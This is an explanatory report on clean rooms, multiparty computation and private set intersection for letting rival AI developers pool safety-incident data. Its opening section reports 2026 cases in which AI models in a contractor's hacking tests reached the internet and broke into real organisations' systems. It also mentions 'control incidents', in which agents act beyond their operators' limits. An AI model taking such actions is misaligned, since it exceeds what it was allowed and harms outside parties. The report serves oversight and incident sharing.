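# Clean rooms, secure enclaves and encrypted computation for joint AI safety analysis

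## What would AI developers analyse together, and why do they not simply share it?

Joint AI safety analysis means assessing the safety of AI models using material that belongs to several parties who will not show it to each other. These parties are mostly developers (the companies that train and own frontier AI models) and evaluators (the outside parties that test those models). They could use several existing tools designed to show participants an agreed result but not the material that went into it. A data clean room is a shared environment in which parties may run only agreed queries on their combined data. Secure multiparty computation is a cryptographic protocol that lets parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside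 it.

Such a result would have been useful in the summer of 2026. Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, runs hacking exercises for several developers. A model is told to break into a fictional company, using machines that should have no internet connection, but one test environment did have one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and then the systems of three real organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had put a Meta model online and the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. By 7 August OpenAI had also acknowledged a case,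 in which a model compromised a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. Google was the last to disclose, on 18 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password at a firm with the same name as the fictional target.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all of these events to a single evaluation scenario. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would concern what models can do.

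A joint count would probably have revealed the pattern sooner, though this is inference. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the firm had declined to say whether any clients beyond the three known ones were affected. Google already knew that it was. With a way to count cases without identifying themselves, the developers could have learned six weeks before the public did that all four of them had had a model reach the internet in this contractor's tests. A count in May would not have shown this, because the developers had not yet found out.

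They would also have had to agree on what to count. Going by the public accounts, the four cases come to eight if they count outside systems entered (assuming no system appears twice), four if they count affected developers, and one if they count root causes. Irregular prefers the last and calls the cases "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Cryptography would keep each party's count confidential, but the total would be meaningless if the four used different definitions.

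A simpler, invented example makes the techniques easier to follow. Four developers, A, B, C and D, had 3, 0, 5 and 2 safety incidents in tests that one outside contractor ran for all of them. They want to know the total, 10, but none of them will reveal its own count. The total would help C judge whether its 5 incidents came from a bad model or a bad contractor, and would help B judge whether it had none because it was careful or because it was lucky.

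### Four kinds of joint work

The simplest kind of joint analysis is adding up private figures to get a single total, as A, B, C and D want to do.

Developers could also match private lists. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have not named the organisations their models entered. The same victim may well be on more than one developer's list, because a single scenario lay behind all the cases and both Google's model and OpenAI's went after a real namesake of a fictional target. A protocol for private set intersection would settle this while revealing only the entries in common and, usually, the lists' sizes. A second use comes from a problem raised in SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on what clients should demand from evaluators. An evaluator may discover months later that it set up a test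 wrongly, and each client then needs to know whether its runs went through the faulty configuration. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 evaluation runs to find its three incidents. Matching the evaluator's list of affected runs against Anthropic's own list would have narrowed the search without exposing any other client's runs.

In the third kind of work, one party tests another's model with a secret benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Today the evaluator usually does this through the developer's own interface (its API), and so sends the developer its prompts in readable form. The developer could instead hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that this almost never happens. A 2026 pilot tried to avoid both kinds of disclosure by putting the model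 and the prompts into an enclave.

The last kind is reading raw findings: transcripts of what a model did in a test, incident reports, and investigators' notes. Anthropic found its incidents this way. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) proposes that consortia pool information about model safety and accidents so that the source stays anonymous but readers can still verify, for instance, that the source works at a particular institution. It gives Microsoft's Bing Chat as a cautionary example, because unverified screenshots of the chatbot's odd behaviour flooded Twitter and some were doctored. Raw findings are also the material for which it is hardest to limit what is revealed. The developers can agree beforehand that a sum will be one number, but someone who reads a transcript to find out what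 went wrong does not know what the answer will look like, and the transcript may contain much other information.

### What each side protects

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what developers and evaluators each keep secret and why. A developer's most important secret is its model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars, and governments have begun to treat the theft of weights as a matter of national security. Developers also protect their architecture and training methods. By another estimate in the paper, algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns them can save a lot of money. Even data that looks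 harmless can reveal these secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word would make an evaluator's statistical analysis much more efficient, but an outsider can use them to work out parts of the architecture.

Training data may hold users' private content, which data protection law restricts, or copyrighted text that the developer would rather not discuss. Details of safeguards would help people get around them. Some findings are also embarrassing or legally risky. Pardesi and Dey reported that a group of state attorneys-general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents after the separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Whatever its safety team thinks, a developer's lawyers will see an incident count as possible evidence.

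Evaluators have less to hide, but their work depends on keeping test prompts secret. Some prompts are dangerous in themselves, such as those that test for serious hacking ability. The more general worry is benchmark contamination. If test prompts end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling them, and the score no longer measures its ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Bucknall and colleagues give an example of how hard this is for outsiders to judge. GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, but the drawing is less impressive given that the training data may have included an online collection of TikZ animals.

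Benchmark makers accept less reliable results to reduce the risk of leaking their test questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from commercial APIs. They concede that this exposure creates a risk of leakage for the semi-private set. Their precautions do not show how much contamination inflates any particular score. Measuring that would require comparing the prompts with the training data, which their respective owners will not show each other.

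Methods and metrics need protection as well. If a developer knows that an evaluator will measure only how many true cases a classifier catches, the developer can raise that figure by letting the classifier flag nearly everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed and other cues, and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer would not need such cues, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and the model stays under its control.

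### The mutual privacy problem

The same paper gives the conflict a definition in terms of sets. Call the developer $M$ and the evaluator $E$, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be everything each of them knows. Within $I_M$ there is a private set $P_M$, which the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and $P_E$ is the evaluator's private set within $I_E$. Each also has requirements: $R_E$ is the part of $I_M$ that the evaluator needs for the evaluation, and $R_M$ is the part of $I_E$ that the developer needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when

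$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants kept private. If only one of the conditions holds, there is a privacy problem, but a one-sided one. (The paper's gloss in words swaps the roles of the two parties; the set conditions are right.)

The first condition is easy to meet, because an evaluator who wants to study a model's internal workings needs the weights or something close to them. The second is less obvious, because the developer may have no direct need to see the prompts, as Bucknall and colleagues grant. But the developer does need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and keeps proper security, and the straightforward way to get it is to watch the evaluator work. A technique might provide that assurance without revealing the prompts.

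The conflict is milder still in the four-developer count. A needs only the total, which none of the four holds, and does not need to know C's 5, so strictly this is not a mutual privacy problem. The conflict arises only because people ordinarily get a total by telling someone their numbers.

Current practice mostly resolves the conflict in the developer's favour. Evaluators work through an API that the developer hosts and could log. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but it is unclear whether evaluators get it or could verify that the developer complies. Since testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty to admit evaluators could instead favour the evaluator and put the model's weights at risk.

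Letting developers watch an evaluation could improve it. After an early audit by the evaluator now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The paper argues that developers could instead give evaluators better access and more information, and that independence justifies having evaluators rediscover a few things. That seems right for a test whose result others will rely on, but less clearly so for exploratory work, where the people who built the model often know best where to look.

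### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the more general term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce a chosen flow of information, specifying who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Such arrangements are much older than computers. A secret ballot lets the public learn the count without revealing individual votes, and a bomb-sniffing dog can check a bag for explosives without anyone seeing its contents.

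Three problems discourage simple sharing, and all three arise in the invented example. The first is copying. Once A has told D that it had 3 incidents, only the law and courtesy stop D from telling a journalist. The second is bundling. To make the 3 believable, A may have to show the incident reports behind it, and with them the model versions and targets. (The paper's illustration is a driving licence, which reveals much more than the holder's age to anyone who checks it.) The four could avoid both problems by giving everything to a trusted intermediary, a person or body allowed to see every participant's material and bound not to pass it on. The third problem is then recursive oversight, because someone has to oversee an intermediary that knows more than any participant. Irregular was in roughly this position in August 2026. It knew about all four clients, and it timed its own report to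 follow their public statements, out of respect for their processes. That is understandable, but clients might still want to learn the total without going through the supplier whose mistake they are counting.

Bluemke and colleagues later added an "edit problem", which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

Against these problems the framework sets five guarantees, which Trask and colleagues liken to the parts of a posted letter.

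- Input privacy is the envelope. Whoever or whatever adds up the four counts does so without learning that they are 3, 0, 5 and 2.
- Output privacy concerns what a recipient can work out from the result, and corresponds to leaving sensitive things out of the letter. From a total of 10, C can deduce that the other three had 5 between them, but not how they divide. If A, B and D compare notes, however, they can deduce C's 5, and no envelope prevents that, because the leak is in the answer.
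- Input verification is the signature. C could enter 0 and turn the total into 5. If the contractor digitally signs each developer's count, C can no longer do this unnoticed.
- Output verification is the wax seal: the four can check that 10 really is the sum of the numbers entered, and not a figure that someone found convenient.
- Flow governance is the safe with a combination lock in which the letter travels. It settles who may change the arrangement. If A, B and D could order a second total that leaves C out, they would get 5 and know C's count by subtraction, so C will want a veto over new queries.

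Not every case needs all five guarantees. For smart electricity meters, Trask and colleagues think one can probably skip the two kinds of verification, since nobody gains by entering false readings. Developers counting their own failures do gain by misreporting, so they can't skip verification. The guarantees also don't settle whether an information flow is good. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must ask for whom a flow is ideal. A perfectly private total of 10 might suit A, B, C and D, while the organisations their models broke into, and everybody else, are told nothing.

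### What developers share today

At present, developers mostly share findings through ordinary disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Such an agreement gives members a channel and some rules for using it, but it does not by itself remove the copying problem, because any member that receives a finding then has a copy of it. It is unclear from the four companies' separate announcements whether they exchanged notes in private during the seven weeks over which those announcements appeared.

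The US government has since opened a second route. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents. The agencies ask these organisations to report "control incidents" and near-misses to offices at the standards institute NIST and at the National Security Agency. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. The agencies also ask for details to be made public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. An agency that received such reports from every developer could add up the counts for A, B, C and D. It would also know each developer's count, so the developers would have to decide whether to trust it with that information.

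## What does a data clean room do, and whom must its users trust?

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, defines a clean room as a service that participants trust to hold their data, enforce the access rules they choose, and analyze the combined data. Much of the demand comes from advertising. In an example from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a newspaper and a grocery store use a clean room to check whether an advertisement worked by seeing what the newspaper's subscribers bought.

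### One query from start to finish

AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* gives the example of a collaboration between a company with sales records and one of its retailers, which has records of returned goods. The company opens the collaboration, the retailer joins, and both turn on query logging. Each registers a table and attaches a rule to it. AWS's clean room service can read the tables where they are already stored.

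The retailer's rule lets the company match customers by a scrambled form of their e-mail address, add up returns, and group them by columns such as state. It does not let the company list individual returns. Every query must join the retailer's table to the company's own, so the company cannot look through customers the two do not share. A row appears in the result only if at least 100 different customers contributed to it. The company asks for returns by state and gets a row for each state that meets this minimum. Both sides then read the logs, and the retailer checks that the query was the one they had agreed on.

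The company already has its answer by then. The service also offers a "custom" rule, under which the owners can approve a query template before anyone runs it, and any one owner can block it. C would want this kind of rule in the four-developer example because it provides the veto over new queries.

### The four developers' table

Suppose A, B, C and D each load a log with one row per incident, giving the developer, the contractor and the month. They want to count incidents by contractor and month. There is only one contractor, so the result should have one row per month.

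They would get nothing under the aggregation rule. It lets a query combine tables only through inner joins, which keep a row only when it has a match in the other table, and B's log is empty, so nothing can match. To stack the tables instead, the four would need the custom rule, which permits most of SQL, although a minimum group size narrows what it permits.

They must also decide what the minimum should count. If it counts incidents, a month with five incidents passes a minimum of five even when all five are developer C's. The minimum has to count developers in order to protect them. The invented figures below show what happens when it does. The middle columns are for the reader, and no participant would see them.

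| Month | A | B | C | D | True total | Developers with an incident | Result, minimum 2 | Result, minimum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | missing | missing |
| May | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | missing |
| June | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| July | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | missing |
| All months | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

A minimum of 2 developers gives weak protection. In May, A can subtract its own 2 incidents from the total of 3 and see that the others had 1 between them. A minimum of 3 is better, but it removes three of the four months and six of the ten incidents. A reader might not notice because, as AWS points out, the output does not indicate that the service has removed anything, so April, May and July would look like months without incidents. A minimum of 4 removes even the overall total, because B has no rows and the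 service finds only three developers.

The four developers could fix this by each submitting a count every month, even when it is zero. Every month would then have four contributors and pass any minimum up to 4, including April, whose single incident belongs to one developer. A minimum of 5 or more would remove every month. Either way, the control would no longer separate the risky months from the safe ones. The control works for the retailer because a state has thousands of customers. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* gives a permitted range of 2 to 100,000, and a group of four is near the bottom of it.

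According to AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, the service does not enforce the minimum on a plain count over one table without grouping or joins. If C let an analyst run any query, the analyst could therefore count the rows in C's log and get 5. C can prevent this by approving each query itself. According to the same page, a minimum also does not stop people from comparing the results of two queries, and customers cannot yet combine it with the usual remedy, differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to results.

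### Which controls are cryptographic

Nearly everything described so far is a software setting. The join rules, minimum sizes, approved templates and logs work because AWS's software applies them to data it can read. AWS advises customers to assume that the person running the query and the other data owners are trying to extract individual records, possibly together, but it does not list itself as a possible adversary.

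LiveRamp, a competing service, describes similar controls in *Set Dataset Analysis Rules*. It blocks queries that seem to break an owner's rules, unless someone chose to skip the rules when assigning the dataset. By default it also keeps fields labelled as personal data out of results, but this does not protect personal data that nobody has labelled.

AWS does have an optional feature that uses cryptography. The participants agree on a secret key outside AWS and encrypt their tables on their own machines before uploading them. AWS's *Column types in Cryptographic Computing for Clean Rooms* distinguishes three ways of treating a column:

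- A fingerprint column holds keyed hashes, scrambled strings that nobody can turn back into the original. The same value always gives the same string, so the service can match two tables without knowing what it has matched.
- A sealed column holds encrypted values that the recipient of the result can decrypt. The service cannot match on it, because the same value looks different each time someone encrypts it.
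- A cleartext column stays readable.

This is good for matching lists. If Anthropic and Meta each supplied fingerprints of the organisations their models had entered, AWS could find the common entries without being able to read any. The two companies would first have to agree on how to write each organisation's entry, since a company's name and its web address give different fingerprints. Repeated values also leak information. AWS notes that the most common fingerprint in a column of American states almost certainly stands for California.

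The feature is little use for adding up figures. AWS's *Cryptographic computing parameters* specifies that a column must be in cleartext before anyone can sum or average it. The four developers could avoid this limit by counting encrypted rows instead, but C's log would still have five rows after encryption, and whoever handles it could count them.

The participants all hold the same key, so the encryption protects them from AWS but does little to protect them from each other. If A got hold of C's encrypted table, A could decrypt the sealed columns and test guesses against the fingerprints. Only the software rules keep A from getting that table. AWS and any one participant could therefore together undo the protection for everyone. Rivals may find this risk hard to accept when the provider is a large cloud company, since several of those companies build or finance frontier models themselves.

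### The FTC staff's warning

Technology Law's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises* reports that staff in the FTC's Office of Technology and its Division of Privacy and Identity Protection published a post about clean rooms on 13 November 2024. The staff wrote that most of these services do not preserve privacy by default. A clean room differs from an ordinary data transfer only in its constraints, and companies have to configure each one. The staff added that services often start by giving both parties full access to everything, so mistakes can have serious consequences. A clean room also gives attackers another place to break into. If it does not require two-factor authentication, a simple phishing attack could expose millions of people's data.

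AWS is an exception to the point about defaults, because nobody can query a table that has no rule, and the aggregation rule requires a minimum of at least 2. The point about configuration still applies, because a minimum of 2 gives almost no protection, and under the custom rule an owner can exempt a column by entering 0.

The post has limited legal weight. AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* notes that it is not an enforcement action and that no commissioner put their name to it. In the same article, Jeffrey Chester, whose consumer group had urged the FTC to investigate, called clean rooms "a tactic to convince uninformed regulators". In February 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) cited the post in telling businesses to put proper security measures in place. Who must ensure that the data are lawful to use is also not settled. The Future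 of Privacy Forum (2024) reports that an advertising standards body gave that duty to whoever contributes the data, while the FTC's 2024 complaint against the data broker X-Mode suggested that recipients have duties too.

FTC staff warned that a clean room can protect the companies' business interests while doing little for the consumers whose data is in it. The organisations that the developers' models broke into would be in the same position as those consumers.

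### Sending the code to the data

In another arrangement, the data stay with their owner and the researcher sends code to run on them. OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds free software for this called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it works. The owner loads the real data onto a secure server and gives the researcher mock data, which have the same structure but are safe to show. The researcher writes and debugs code on the mock data, then submits it with an explanation of its purpose. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real data and the researcher receives only the result.

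OpenMined tried this on a large scale with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups. New Zealand and France set it up after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. In 2022 the coalition started a project to let outsiders study recommendation algorithms. RNZ (2022) reported that the project had a budget of about US$1.5 million over nine months, that New Zealand and Microsoft contributed money, and that Twitter supported development. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in a British government catalogue, states that when the first stage ended in November 2023, the software was installed at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, and four outside researchers were sending queries.

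LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed in one session. OpenDP, the project behind the noise-adding software, explains that LinkedIn required differential privacy and gave the researchers a budget that capped how much their answers could reveal in total. Dailymotion supplied 10 million recommendation records. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dailymotion's staff instead approved each query by hand. This is hard to reconcile with OpenMined's catalogue entry, which says that differential privacy applied to all results.

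The researchers found that Dailymotion's main algorithm gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos. On LinkedIn the top 10% received 25% under the AI ranking system and 23% under the traditional one, a gap too small to mean much. Dailymotion's main algorithm recommended videos across the whole range of a score for violent and sexual content, while two smaller algorithms recommended only videos in the lower half. Beers and Toner write that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

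Wagh and colleagues also found that technology, finance and law were two to three times as common on LinkedIn as in American employment. They present this as evidence of algorithmic bias, but it could simply reflect who uses LinkedIn. None of these findings bears directly on how people become radicalised, which was the reason for the project.

Dailymotion and LinkedIn let outsiders analyse production data that they would not hand over, and Beers and Toner credit the arrangement at Dailymotion with avoiding an extensive legal review. Wagh and colleagues write that the LinkedIn queries could not have succeeded without mock data. But the mock data were smaller and tidier than the real data, which had long tails and many outliers, so the researchers had to learn about the real data through one request after another. Safety incidents are themselves outliers, so mock incident logs would probably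 be even more misleading.

The pilot also relied less on cryptography than the design that Wagh and colleagues propose, in which several servers combine results without any of them seeing the parts. At both companies, a single server combined the results, and access control plus either noise or a human reviewer provided the protection. According to the catalogue entry, a company could not yet use the software alone on private data. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo Transparency* (2025) still described a wider research network as something the participants would like to build.

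### What this leaves for AI developers

A commercial clean room suits list matching best of the four kinds of joint work. The contractor could supply the identifiers of its faulty test runs and a developer the identifiers of its own, and AWS could return the overlap without being able to read either list. A clean room can also compute a joint total, but the operator must see the figures or the row counts, and breaking the total down by month quickly causes the problem shown in the table above.

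Clean rooms of this kind are not suited to testing a model with a secret benchmark. They query tables, and in the Christchurch arrangement the owner reads the researcher's code before running it, so any prompts in that code would not stay secret. They are only partly suited to sharing raw findings. Approved code could count how often a known error occurs in a developer's transcripts, but a researcher who does not yet know what went wrong would not know what code to write.

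Sending code to the data removes the need for an outside operator, but the researcher must then trust the data's owner, which in a safety evaluation would be the company being checked. The researcher has to believe that the owner loaded the complete log, ran the code as submitted and reported the true result. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the owner can also reject any question, and they suggest legislation for research that companies would rather refuse.

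With this method, A, B, C and D could each run the agreed count on their own logs, but whoever added the results (3, 0, 5 and 2) would see all four numbers unless the addition took place inside an enclave or under a cryptographic protocol.

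## How can rivals compute a joint figure without any of them seeing the inputs?

With secure multiparty computation, nobody needs to see all four numbers. The idea goes back to a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will tell the other how much he has. Yao showed that they can find out by exchanging messages, without revealing their wealth to each other or to a trusted intermediary.

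A and C could use this method to find out which of them had more incidents. C writes a list with one entry for every count A might have. Because C had 5 incidents, the entries for 0 to 4 read "C has more", and those from 5 upwards read "C does not have more". A had 3, so it opens the entry for 3 using oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets a receiver open one item on a sender's list without seeing the others and without the sender learning which one it opened. A reads "C has more" and tells C. The list would be far too long for comparing fortunes, so later protocols work on the binary digits of the numbers.

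Cryptographers also use the imaginary intermediary to define security. A protocol is secure if participants learn nothing from its messages that they could not have worked out from their own inputs and the intermediary's answer. The definition does not cover what participants can infer from the answer itself.

### Adding with random shares

For a sum, the four developers can use additive secret sharing. They agree to calculate modulo 101, subtracting 101 from any result until it lies between 0 and 100. A picks three random numbers, say 40, 22 and 90, and then chooses a fourth, 53, so that all four add up to its count. The sum is 205, and subtracting 101 twice leaves 3. A keeps the 40 and sends 22 to B, 90 to C and 53 to D. The others split their counts in the same way.

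| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Share held by D | Row sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 40 | 22 | 90 | 53 | 3 |
| B's count | 17 | 64 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| C's count | 71 | 35 | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| D's count | 9 | 88 | 27 | 80 | 2 |
| Column sum modulo 101 | 36 | 7 | 84 | 85 | 10 |

Each developer adds up its own column and announces the sum. The four sums, 36, 7, 84 and 85, total 212, which is 10 modulo 101. This works because the sixteen shares have the same total whether you add them by rows or by columns.

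Suppose B, C and D pool their shares of A's count before anyone announces a sum. They have 22, 90 and 53, which make 64 modulo 101, and they lack A's 40. If the missing share were 37, A's count would be 0. If it were 42, the count would be 5. Every possible count from 0 to 100 goes with exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely, so the three know no more about A's count than they did before. More computing power would not help them, because the shares they hold simply do not contain the answer. (Once the total is out, subtraction still gives them A's count.)

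The modulus has to be larger than any total that could occur. With a modulus of 101, a true total of 111 would also come out as 10, so real systems use much larger numbers.

Many statistics can be computed from totals alone. Dividing the total by four gives the average, 2.5. If each developer also enters the square of its count, the second total is 9 + 0 + 25 + 4 = 38, and the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 38/4 − 2.5² = 3.25. The developers should consider whether they want the variance, though, because the two totals together reveal the four counts. Only 0, 2, 3 and 5 add up to 10 and have squares that add up to 38.

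### Why multiplication needs communication

To add secret numbers, each developer adds up its own column of shares and sends one number at the end. Multiplication is harder because if the parties hold shares of two secret numbers $x$ and $y$, then $xy$ includes terms such as A's share of $x$ times B's share of $y$, and no party holds both shares.

The usual solution is a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Beforehand, the parties obtain shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$, none of which anyone knows. They then reveal two differences, $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$. These give nothing away, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the parties use them only once. The product is

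$$xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c.$$

Everyone knows $d$ and $e$, so each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. For example, if $x = 3$, $y = 5$, $a = 60$ and $b = 9$, then $c = 35$ (540 modulo 101), $d = 44$ and $e = 97$. The four terms are 26, 93, 63 and 35, which sum to 217, or 15 modulo 101.

To reveal $d$ and $e$, every party must send a message and wait for the others. Independent multiplications can share a round of messages, but a multiplication that uses the result of another needs a new round. Even checking whether C's count is above average takes many multiplications, because a comparison works through the binary digits. A language model needs billions of multiplications to write each token (a word or part of a word), and each of its layers can start only after the previous one has finished.

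### What rivals must assume about each other

Any promise of security depends on an adversary model, a set of assumptions about how participants may misbehave. A semi-honest participant, also called honest but curious, runs the software as agreed but studies everything it receives. The addition above is secure against semi-honest participants. It is fairly plausible to assume that companies under contract are semi-honest, because an employee or an audit could expose a company that deliberately changed the software, while nobody would notice a company studying its own logs. This assumption does not cover a company whose systems an intruder controls.

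A malicious participant departs from the protocol. D could wait until the others have announced 36, 7 and 84 and then announce 80 instead of 85. The others would compute a total of 5, and only D would know that the correct total was 10. Protocols with malicious security attach a secret check value to each share, so that a false announcement fails the check and the run stops. This requires extra computation, and it does not show whether D entered its true count.

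Some protocols also assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the participants neither cheat nor pool what they know. These protocols tend to be faster, and some can finish even if a participant drops out. But among four developers, an honest majority allows for only one bad participant. Any two could pool what they know, and the other two would probably never find out. Additive sharing protects A even if B, C and D all collude before the total comes out, but nobody gets a total if D goes offline halfway.

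Companies can instead send their shares to two or three outside servers. They then have to trust the operators not to collude, and the risk of collusion depends on who owns and pays those operators.

### Matching lists of accounts and prompts

Developers could use private set intersection to find abusive accounts that had used more than one company's model, or attack prompts (texts that get a model past its safeguards) that more than one company had seen. Exchanging scrambled entries would not be safe, because anyone can scramble a list of likely e-mail addresses the same way and look for matches. AWS's shared key does not stop participants from doing this to each other.

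In a standard protocol, A and D each have a secret key, $a$ and $d$ respectively. A turns each entry $x$ on its list into a number $H(x)$, raises it to the power $a$ and sends the result to D, which raises it to the power $d$ and sends it back. They do the same with D's list, starting with D. Each entry $x$ on either list has now become $H(x)^{ad}$, because the order of the two powers makes no difference, so an entry on both lists gives the same number on each. They calculate modulo a very large prime, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the keys. A can test a guess about D's list only by putting the guess on its own list, so a limit on list length also limits guessing.

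Private set intersection (PSI) is a mature technology. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) lists two existing uses, finding which of a person's contacts use an app and checking whether a password has leaked.

Exact matching works for account identifiers, which are either the same or different. Attack prompts are harder to match, because people reword them, and changing a single comma gives a completely different $H(x)$. A fuzzy version of the protocol represents each prompt as a point with many coordinates, placed so that similar texts lie close together, and reports a match when two points are within a chosen distance. One could do this with exact matching by listing every point near each prompt, but the lists would be very long. If coordinates are whole numbers and each may differ by up to 2, a prompt with 10 coordinates has $5^{10}$ neighbours, almost ten million,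 and representations of text usually have hundreds of coordinates.

Researchers have found much better methods. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents protocols whose overhead grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. It also sets out the assumptions behind such protocols, for example that each entry in a list is clearly separate from all the others in at least one coordinate. A list of attack prompts could easily violate that assumption because it would contain many near-copies, though a developer could merge those first. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) still describes the field as comparatively early-stage and the efficiency of existing protocols as unsatisfactory.

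Humanitarian organisations face a similar problem when checking whether the same person has registered with two of them. *xDup* (2026) proposes turning each record into a string of bits and counting two records as a match if only a few bits differ. Two outside computers do the comparison, each holding one share of every string. Developers could copy this design, but they would first have to agree on how to turn a prompt into bits and how similar two prompts must be to count as the same attack.

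### Wages in Boston and taxes in Estonia

Employers in Greater Boston have used multiparty computation for about a decade to measure the pay gap between men and women. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the method. Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers and gives the university only the sum, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals. This is additive sharing with two shares per number, and the university and the third party could recover each employer's pay totals if they compared what they hold.

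The study has worked at a useful scale. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* gives 69 companies with 112,600 employees for the 2016 report and 134 companies with 156,000 employees for 2021. The latest round had 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations, about 11% of the area's employees, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). That round found a gender wage gap of 12 cents on the dollar, down from 21 two years earlier. The gap narrowed partly because men's pay fell, and the researchers said their data could not explain why. Developers who compute only a total number of incidents could likewise be unable to explain why it changed.

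*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 Estonian study of whether students who worked during their degree were more likely to graduate late. The tax board had the incomes and the education ministry had the study records, but tax secrecy was an obstacle to combining them. Under an older workaround, the tax board merged the records and removed every group of fewer than three people, which would have excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students. The 2015 study kept those students by linking about ten million tax records to half a million education records on Sharemind, a multiparty computation platform.

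*Students and Taxes* describes considerable legal and organisational work. The data protection authority accepted the system only after a lengthy review, the tax board took part in an audit of the code, and the data owners, server hosts and statistician all signed contracts. Rival developers will probably need similar reviews and contracts, because a company's lawyers will not approve a protocol just because it has been proved secure.

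### SCRAM, the closest precedent

SCRAM, a platform built at MIT to measure cyber risk (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, *SCRAM*, 2020), is closer to what the developers need, because the companies that used it pooled data on their own security failures. It combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. For example, a computer without the key can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 5 and produce a result that decrypts to 8.

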